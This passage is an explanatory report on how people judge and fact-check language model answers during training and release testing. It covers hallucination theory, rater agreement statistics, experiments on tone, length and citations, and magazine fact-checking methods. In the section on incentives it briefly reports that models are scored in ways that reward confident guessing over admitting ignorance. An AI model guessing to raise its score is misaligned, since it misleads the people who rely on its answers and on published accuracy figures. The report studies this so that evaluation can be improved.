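# Human fact-checking and plausibility judgments in testing language model answers before release

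## What it means for an answer to be plausible, supported or correct

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Many people now ask them factual questions, and some of the answers are wrong. Before a company releases a model, people and other programs therefore judge samples of its answers, both to train the model and to find out how often it errs. A person can judge an answer by reading it and deciding whether it seems right, or by checking its statements against sources. Reading takes less time, but it lets through false statements that look just like true ones, which language models are especially prone to make.

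Suppose someone asks a model who discovered penicillin, and the model produces this (invented) answer:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 while working at St Mary's Hospital in London. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain in 1946.

A reader with a general education will recognise Fleming, may half remember the 1920s, and has no reason to doubt the rest. A prize just after the war seems reasonable for a drug that had just proved itself during it. Someone who looks everything up will confirm Fleming, 1928, St Mary's and the two other laureates, but will find that the prize was awarded in 1945. Readers can't detect the wrong year from the wording, because correcting that one digit would make the sentence true without changing how well it reads.

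A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false by itself. The answer's two sentences contain five claims: the discoverer, the year, the hospital, the shared prize and the year of the prize. A *plausibility judgment* is a verdict someone reaches on an answer by reading it, without consulting any source. A *fact-check* is a verdict someone reaches on a claim by comparing it with evidence from outside the answer. A reader who remembers that the prize was awarded in 1945 will catch the error, but that is still a plausibility judgment, and it is only as reliable as the reader's memory.

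In this report, a *rater* is a person who scores or compares answers, usually by reading them, and a *checker* is a person who looks up evidence before giving a verdict. A *grader* is a program, usually another language model, that gives the verdict in place of a person. A *missed error* is a false claim or wrong answer that a rater, checker or grader accepts.

### Supported by what?

A checker also has to know what to compare a claim with. A claim is *factually correct* if it agrees with the world. It is *faithful* if a particular source or reference answer supports it, whether or not that source is right. The two are easy to confuse because tests of factual correctness usually give the checker a reference answer, and comparing a claim with that answer feels like checking the facts.

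Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two standards out as labelling rules. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a false or unfounded statement by a model, and a label of 1 means that the answer contains one. For an answer $a$, a reference $R$ and a claim $c$:

$$y_{\text{faith}}=1\quad\text{if, for some } c \text{ in } a,\quad R\not\models c$$

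$$y_{\text{fact}}=1\quad\text{if, for some } c \text{ in } a,\quad R\models\neg c\ \text{ or }\ c \text{ is both specific and false}$$

In words, an answer fails on faithfulness if the reference does not support every claim in it. It fails on correctness only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific detail (a date, a name, a number) that is false. Suppose the reference for the penicillin question is just "Alexander Fleming". The rules then sort some possible answers like this:

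| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Alexander Fleming." | passes | passes |
| "Alexander Fleming, in 1928." | fails | passes |
| "Alexander Fleming, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1946." | fails | fails |
| "Howard Florey." | fails | fails |
| "I am not sure." | passes | passes |

The rules lead to different verdicts on "in 1928", a true detail that the reference lacks. Chatty models often add such details, and when Valjakka and colleagues gave automated graders the faithfulness rule, most of them rejected many answers that a human annotator had found correct. The last row shows that neither rule measures usefulness, since an answer with no specific claims has nothing to get wrong.

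Despite its name, the correctness rule still depends heavily on the reference. Annotators in the study first compared each answer with the reference, and checked Wikipedia or searched the web only when the reference did not settle a claim. If a reference is wrong or out of date, annotators following this procedure can accept a false answer that matches it and reject a true one that does not. The researchers did not record how often annotators used outside sources, so nobody can tell how many labels depend on them.

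For some tasks, faithfulness to a source is the right standard. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. A checker can establish that the summary is unfaithful from the article alone. Problems arise when an evaluation meant to measure truth measures overlap with a reference instead.

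Papers also use the same terms differently. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, marked an answer as unfaithful if it misinterpreted the question. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses "faithful" to mean that the uncertainty in a model's wording matches the uncertainty in its internal state, and proposes keeping "hallucination" for confident errors. Under the correctness rule above, one false date makes the whole answer incorrect, but the *HalluScore* annotators labelled an otherwise sound answer as free of hallucination and recorded the inaccurate words separately. The penicillin answer could therefore be labelled both incorrect and free of hallucination, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

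### Why false statements come out fluent

Language models give plausible but wrong answers partly because of pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to an enormous collection of text. The statements in that text are not labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution from them. A large model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If it has learned the form of a sentence about someone's birthday but not the date, it can still complete the sentence, and the result will be grammatical, specific and probably wrong.

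Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made this argument precise by relating generation to an easier task. Take an even mix of valid statements and random false ones, and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Call the share that it sorts wrongly $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Then the share of false statements in the model's own output obeys

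$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta .$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is tiny for birthdays (one right date against 364 wrong ones). The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also produce wrong ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derived a more concrete bound in a simplified setting. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. They also point out that models rarely get country capitals wrong,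 since these appear in the text many times.

A language model is most likely to get a fact wrong when few people have written it down, and a rater who judges by reading is unlikely to know that fact either. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The university was right, but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001. A reader who knew Kalai's field would, if anything, find the invented title more convincing than someone outside it would.

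The theorem covers pretrained models only. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", and the bound would not apply to a model that did so whenever it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models this way, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such tests, guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI published an example from two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong.

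The same trade-off appears in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. It reports that, without sources to consult, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that most progress on such questions has come from expanding models' knowledge rather than improving their ability to detect its limits, which would mean that errors have become rarer but no easier to spot.

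### Where people can step in

After pretraining there are three points at which people can check answers, and a missed error does different damage at each.

In supervised tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers, which people may write, edit or select. A checker can review the examples before training. If a false claim stays in, the model learns to reproduce it, and perhaps also learns a more general habit of stating things it has no basis for.

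Preference training usually comes next. Raters see two or more answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well with it. Other methods train the language model on the choices directly. Either way, if raters keep preferring a confident answer with an invented date to a correct answer without one, training will carry that preference over to questions no rater saw.

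Release evaluation is the testing a developer does on a finished model before making it available. An error that checkers miss at this stage no longer affects the model's training, but it makes the model look more accurate than it is to the people deciding whether to release it and to everyone who reads the published score.

In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points during training, but the evaluations in its card come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. It also hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so paid human judgment is part of both training and testing. In the card's paragraph on these workers, Anthropic does not say whether they look anything up.

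### Measuring agreement between two judges

Whatever the stage, two people will sometimes disagree about the same claim, and a developer will want to know how often. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading here. Suppose checkers A and B each label the same 100 claims:

| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: true** | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| **A: false** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

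They agree on 85 claims. But both call most claims true, so they would often agree even if each handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Both would say "true" on $0.75\times0.80=0.60$ of the claims and "false" on $0.25\times0.20=0.05$, which makes 0.65 by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two checkers covered:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.65}{1-0.65}\approx 0.57$$

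where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled the same 300 answers and agreed on 271 of them, about 90%, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Raw agreement was only five points higher than in the invented table, but kappa was far higher because correct and false answers were more evenly mixed and chance agreement was only about one half. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out a scale by McHugh on which 0.808 counts as "strong" and 0.57 as "weak". Other scales set lower thresholds, and the thresholds on all of them are conventions.

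When one label is rare, kappa can be low even if raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.027 because nearly all the responses were the same. The same problem can arise when people check an accurate model's claims. Most of the claims are true, so a low kappa may reflect a handful of disputed cases, and a high percentage of agreement may reflect little more than both checkers marking most claims as true.

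Agreement also doesn't establish that either judge is right. Two raters who both find 1946 believable will agree perfectly about the penicillin answer. To measure accuracy, a project needs to include *known-answer items*, claims that someone has already established as true or false, which the checkers cannot tell apart from the others.

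## How people judge an answer by reading it, and which errors they miss

People judging an answer's plausibility can notice when it contradicts itself, misses the question, or conflicts with something they know. They also notice its length and detail, how confident it sounds, and whether it cites anything. Contradictions and conflicts with solid knowledge are good evidence of an error. Length, detail and tone are poor evidence of whether an answer is correct, but in experiments they change people's verdicts considerably. Citations mainly help readers who open them.

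Most of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which made far more errors than current models do, so their error counts no longer apply. Their findings about readers probably hold up better, because an incorrect date, for example, still looks as plausible as a correct one.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is correct from the text alone. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 answers each. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the trivia group not to look anything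 up.

They scored the estimates with a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which has a simple reading here:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(\text{confidence in a random correct answer}>\text{confidence in a random wrong one})$$

A score of 1 means that readers always have more confidence in the correct answer than in the incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Readers scored 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which readers never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the probabilities contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of the answers conveyed very little of it to readers.

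The questions were hard for the participants. On the multiple-choice questions in both of the study's experiments, participants also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Departing from the model's answer therefore made them slightly less accurate, which is roughly what one would expect from people judging exam answers in subjects they had not studied.

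### What readers catch

Readers catch some other faults much more reliably. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries written by several models. As an attention check, they included responses that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. Raters also agreed closely about whether a response refused the request (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance much as kappa does), but less closely about whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

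Raters marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong, and as self-contradictory, more often than on-topic responses from the same models, even though Hosking and colleagues had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, a developer who adds a "factual error" box to a rating form may partly be collecting the rater's general opinion a second time.

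Contradictions within an answer should be the easiest factual errors to catch, because the reader needs only the text to spot them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to measure how often people do. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. Participants could open Theta's sources if it gave any, but the researchers asked them not to search for themselves. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In the wrong version, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half.

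Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself like this, but they still gave Theta's answer as their own 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers did not plant them. They turned up in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

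People can only compare an answer with what they believe, some of which is wrong, so their own knowledge can decide whether they judge it correctly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes two examples from conversations between chatbots and ordinary users. In one, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. In the other, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the correct replies for propaganda.

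It is less clear how much expertise helps in general. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The free version at the time used GPT-3.5. The researchers compared each answer with the accepted human one and with documentation, which took about 216 hours, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They then gave 12 programmers up to eight of the questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a human one. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight.

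The programmers failed to identify the wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they could search the web, read documentation and run the code. Some of their verdicts therefore amounted to fact-checks, but hurried ones, because they had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which leaves two minutes per answer. Ten of the twelve said they looked for flaws in the logic, and seven said they searched for unfamiliar terms. Afterwards, six attributed their mistakes to a lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missed errors and familiarity with the topic, but 12 people are too few to rule one out.

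### Arguments that move common sense

*Everything is Plausible* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2025), published the next year as *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), tested whether arguments sway people's judgments on everyday questions, where everyone is an expert. The study used 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge of the world. Each question came with the answer that the test counts as right and one that it counts as wrong, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. People saw the argument for, the argument against, or both, and rated the answers on a scale from 1 ("impossible") through 3 ("plausible") to 5 ("very likely"). The study compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings that other people had given earlier without seeing any argument.

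One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against it was that in many households a bedroom is a communal space shared with others. The argument contains no evidence about this person or this bedroom. It only describes a circumstance in which the answer would be wrong, and anyone could have thought of it. Arguments like this had a large effect:

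| Change in mean rating | Right answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Argument against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

An argument for a wrong answer made it look almost half a point better, and an argument against a right answer cost it more than a full point. On the social questions, right answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 of wrong answers with an argument in their favour. (Raters saw one answer at a time, so nobody made that comparison directly.)

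Arguments for right answers slightly lowered the ratings of those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that someone who already considers an answer very likely may take an argument that it is plausible as a sign that it is only plausible. Favourable arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers, which partly offset this drop and may explain why their overall effect on the social questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The other shifts were all significant.

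These questions are about what is likely, so the ratings don't measure how often people would accept a false date. They do give some reason to doubt raters who might say they know nonsense when they see it. The raters here changed their minds about bedrooms, and chatbots usually supply a supporting argument with an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Detail and length

A plain answer gives readers little to judge it by. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some of Theta's answers were one sentence long and others came with a paragraph of explanation. When the answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Explanations also raised participants' ratings of how well justified the answers were from under 3 to about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, with about the same increase for right and wrong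 answers.

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers ran a pilot and kept only questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly, so the wrong answers were the intuitive ones. Not all errors in real use are like this, and the acceptance rates would be lower for a more ordinary mix. But these errors matter most to a developer who relies on readers to catch mistakes, because intuition leads readers towards the wrong answer.

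Longer explanations make readers more confident in an answer even when the answer is the same. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations of three lengths: long ones with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones with a median of 24 to 34, and a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with the nine-word statement alone, and most confident in those with long explanations. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, a difference small enough that the data favoured no effect.

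Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues likewise gave longer responses better scores, until the responses became repetitive. But each extra detail is usually another claim that could be wrong. If the invented penicillin answer in the previous section had stopped after its first sentence, it would have contained no error, but it would also have seemed less thorough.

### Confident and friendly wording

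The clearest evidence on tone comes from a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They gave several models the same requests as before, with a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error. The three researchers then annotated 300 examples carefully themselves, as an estimate of the true rate. Leaving out responses in which the model declined to answer, they counted the following shares with a factual error:

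| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most errors in cautious responses and the fewest in authoritative ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught a little over half of the errors in cautious responses, about a fifth in ordinary ones and under a tenth in authoritative ones. Those fractions are rough, because the researchers annotated only a sample and knew what they were testing. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. None of this would explain why the crowdworkers marked fewer errors where the researchers found more.

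The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Workers earned £0.60 for examining two responses for a list of error types, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is too little time to look up every fact in two how-to guides, and most of their verdicts were probably plausibility judgments.

Instructions to use simple or complex language mattered less. Crowdworkers marked errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

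A friendly style, like a confident one, seems to make an answer more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in a more or less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found it more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, so the style added credibility even to statements that many readers should have been able to reject from general knowledge.

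A model's tone can help readers judge its answers if it matches the model's internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less prone to overestimate the model. But models often express the wrong amount of doubt. The finding is also of limited use when testing a model, because a rater who relies on the model's stated confidence isn't checking the answer independently and will accept errors that are stated confidently.

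### The look of citations

Citing a source lets readers check a claim, but it also makes the answer look as if someone has already checked it. Kim and colleagues could observe both effects because they recorded whether participants opened the links. Sources without an explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, but adding an explanation brought it back up to 76.9%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer more than 60% of the time, though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

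Sources raised people's confidence even when the model's answer was wrong. Where Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although 68% of those final answers were wrong. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible to them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which reports three rounds of people evaluating several models, also concludes that fluent language and citation practices can hide factual mistakes from evaluators. The conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined included invented book titles credited to real authors, which nobody could tell from genuine references just by looking at them.

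Liao and Sundar tried different ways of prompting people to check information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before going on, and some could choose whether to click one. The icon made no difference. Trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. Similarly, in the Theta experiment, showing people sources had much less effect than their checking them.

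### Choosing between answers

The readers discussed so far were trying to work out what is true. Raters in preference training and visitors to public leaderboards instead pick the answer they like better, and they may choose an answer even when they notice an error in it.

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tested which answers people prefer when they don't have to spot the errors themselves. They ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 300 people, each of whom made five choices. In one experiment, 71 people compared two ChatGPT replies to a question about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. In one reply, ChatGPT said that it might not know, and in the other it gave a false answer. The instructions explained that one of the two interactions contained false information. People chose the false answer 69.6% of the time. Another 80 people made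 the same kind of choice, knowing that they would then have to judge whether a sentence from the reply was true and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the false answer 68.3% of the time.

The other two experiments compared an ordinary ChatGPT reply with a copy that had its true statements in bold and underlined and its false ones in grey and crossed out. Participants chose the unmarked version 60.1% of the time, but only 51% of the time when a question about its truth followed. Appearance explained some of this preference, since participants commented that the unmarked version was neater.

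Participants in the same experiments rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and a reply that admits ignorance gives them nothing to use, so their choices don't establish that people want to be misled. The statistical tests also treated five choices by one person as if five people had made them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The finding is still a concern for anyone who trains a model on such choices, because a third of people or fewer picked the honest reply even when told which reply was honest, and raters in ordinary work aren't told.

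The programmers studied by Kabir and colleagues preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so choosing at random would have given a wrong one 63% of the time, not far below 77%. Participants praised ChatGPT's answers for being well structured and polite, and one said ChatGPT seemed to be trying to teach them something.

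Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked at what happens outside an experiment. They drew 50 conversations at random from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models and rated the replies, and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. With a sample of 12, the true share of factual responses containing an error could be from about 43% to 95%, and two cases show only that users sometimes choose the least accurate option, not how often. The kinds of error are more informative than the counts. Most were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers. Some were false statistics that reputable publications had repeated, so a quick search might have seemed to confirm them.

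Most of the 50 conversations were not about facts. People asked for recipes or cities to visit, talked about their feelings, or discussed politics and morals. No source can settle whether a condolence letter sounds warmer or which of two endings suits a story, so the reader's reaction is the measurement. Reading is also a sensible first pass for factual answers, because it removes off-topic replies and some contradictions with little effort. Developers run into difficulty when they use one overall score to measure both readers' reactions and factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues modelled how different faults lowered raters' overall scores and found that refusing the request had the largest effect, while factual errors had a much smaller one.

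### How many errors get through

A small calculation shows what a reader's mistakes do to a batch of answers. All the rates in it are invented. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong, and that a reader rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader accepts** | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| **Reader rejects** | 40 | 45 | 85 |
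| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 accepted answers, 60 (6.6%) are errors the reader missed. Reading lowered the error rate by about a third, from 10%, but also led to the rejection of 45 correct answers. If a reader caught 90% of the wrong answers and still rejected 5% of the right ones, only 10 of the 865 accepted answers (1.2%) would be wrong.

In general, write $e$ for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, $c$ for the share of wrong answers that the reader catches, and $r$ for the share of right answers that the reader rejects. Then

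$$\text{wrong among accepted}=\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-r)}\qquad \text{wrong among rejected}=\frac{ec}{ec+(1-e)r}$$

Now take a much better model, wrong only 1% of the time, and the same reader. To keep the numbers whole, suppose that it gives 10,000 answers. The reader catches 40 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 40 of the 535 rejections are real errors, or about 7.5%. The four combinations compare as follows, with $r$ at 5% throughout:

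| Model's error rate | Wrong answers caught | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.63% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.11% | 15% |

As models improve, a reader's objections become less reliable, even if the reader judges as well as before. If a developer discarded the rejected answers or trained the model to avoid them, most of the answers affected would be correct. Catching 90% of errors instead of 40% would only double the share of rejections that are justified. Rejecting fewer right answers helps more, since lowering $r$ from 5% to 1% would raise that share from 7.5% to 29%.

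The same reader would reject 8.5% of the first model's answers and 5.4% of the second's. A developer who took the rejection rate as the error rate would therefore conclude that the error rate had fallen by about a third, when it had actually fallen by nine tenths.

The formula for accepted answers also implies that reading lowers the share of errors only if $c$ is greater than $r$, that is, if the reader rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Readers don't always do this. When Theta gave explanations without sources, participants rejected 17.2% of its wrong answers and 21.8% of its right ones. At those rates, a batch with 10% errors would have 10.5% after reading, so the developer would have done better to accept every answer. Those questions were chosen to be counterintuitive, so this is close to a worst case, but a test set built from a model's most convincing mistakes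 would resemble it.

A second reader can catch errors that the first one misses. If two people each missed 60% of errors independently, and one rejection were enough to discard an answer, only 36% of errors would get past both, although more right answers would be discarded too. The experiments above suggest that the actual share of missed errors would be higher. Both readers respond to the same confident tone, supporting paragraph and row of links, so an error that got past the first is more likely than average to get past the second.

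## What a professional fact-check involves

Journalists were checking texts against outside evidence long before language models existed. The New Yorker, an American magazine, had a head checker by 1936. Magazine checkers go through an article before publication, with its author's help. Newer organisations such as Full Fact, a British charity, check statements that politicians, newspapers and social media users have already made in public. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets a code of practice for these organisations, and independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria.

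### Listing the claims and choosing among them

In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) describes how she checked part of a 2015 article about the Islamic State for The Atlantic. She read the piece several times, then asked the author where everything came from and what he was most worried about. She underlined every fact in red pencil and ticked each one off when she had confirmed it. New checkers at The New Yorker do the same on their first assignment, and end up underlining almost every word. When a New Yorker short story mentioned yellow bird droppings, the checker consulted ornithological sources to find out whether a bird could produce them.

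Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025) describes a paper-based system in which each fact had a number that matched an entry in a list of sources. Numbering exposes claims that have no source, which are easy to overlook in prose.

Checkers verify the facts that an opinion depends on, but not the opinion itself. Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017) reports a talk by Peter Canby, who ran the magazine's checking department. Canby said that the harder part of the job is "fact-based opinions", and that checkers object when an argument has "egregious missing ingredients". Full Fact's *How we fact check* explains that the organization checks the assumption behind a claim as well as the evidence for it, because people can use correct information to make a misleading point.

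Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had to separate fact from opinion in model answers. They collected 1,913 claims from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and three professional annotators judged each one. The annotators could not evaluate the claim that Japan "allocates a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students, because it gives no standard for "large". They could have checked a specific figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. The annotators also set aside statements about what a government should do and a model's remarks about its own limits. For reasons like these, 9% of the claims were uncheckable.

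A magazine checker verifies everything and only has to choose what to do first. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* advises contacting people early and working through the easier facts while waiting for replies. Organisations that check public debate have to be selective. Full Fact gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, and also considers how misleading a claim is and whether it can get the claim corrected. FactCheckNI's *Process*, from a similar body in Northern Ireland, gives only two criteria, whether a claim is important and whether anyone can check it. A developer with a million model answers also has to be selective, and will usually have to choose between checking a few answers completely and checking only the riskiest claims in many.

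### Finding evidence and recording it

The checker then traces each claim to its original source. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* commits members to using the best primary source available and explaining why if they have to rely on a secondary one. Full Fact prefers a table of data or a legal document to a press release about it, because the press release may contain mistakes. The checker also has to read the source. Canby explained in *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* that if a writer for the magazine relied on a US Geological Survey report, the checker makes sure that the writer "read it correctly".

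IFCN members compare each key element of a claim with more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant. An extra source helps only if it is independent. Five newspapers that copied a number from the same press release count as one piece of evidence, and a checker who counts them as five will be overconfident. New Yorker checkers use the writer's notes and also phone the people in the article because, in Canby's experience, notes can be wrong too. IFCN members also try to contact whoever made the claim, and they publish the evidence for and against their verdict.

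Some claims need to be checked with an expert. The Atlantic article stated that Islamic State leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliph. One of the author's main sources had told him so, and the draft reported the interview accurately. But when Rolzhausen asked the source directly, he softened his position. She then consulted a preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar who studied it, and both found the wording too strong.

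After reaching a verdict, the checker records the evidence in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The annotators employed by Niwa and colleagues noted the web address, the passage they relied on and the time. If a claim was false, they also marked the shortest stretch of text that had to change to make it true. At Full Fact, a second researcher reviews every article before publication, and the director may also review it if the topic is politically sensitive.

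Errors still get through, and Canby called them "inevitable and constant". One of his favourites was a cartoon of a penguin that wished to be known as an Arctic-American, which led a biologist to write in and point out that there are no penguins in the Arctic. IFCN members publish a corrections policy for such errors and try to make sure that people who saw the mistake also see the correction.

### Why checkers leave the page

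Before relying on a web page as evidence, a checker must decide whether to trust it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students do this on live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could leave the page and search for anything they liked.

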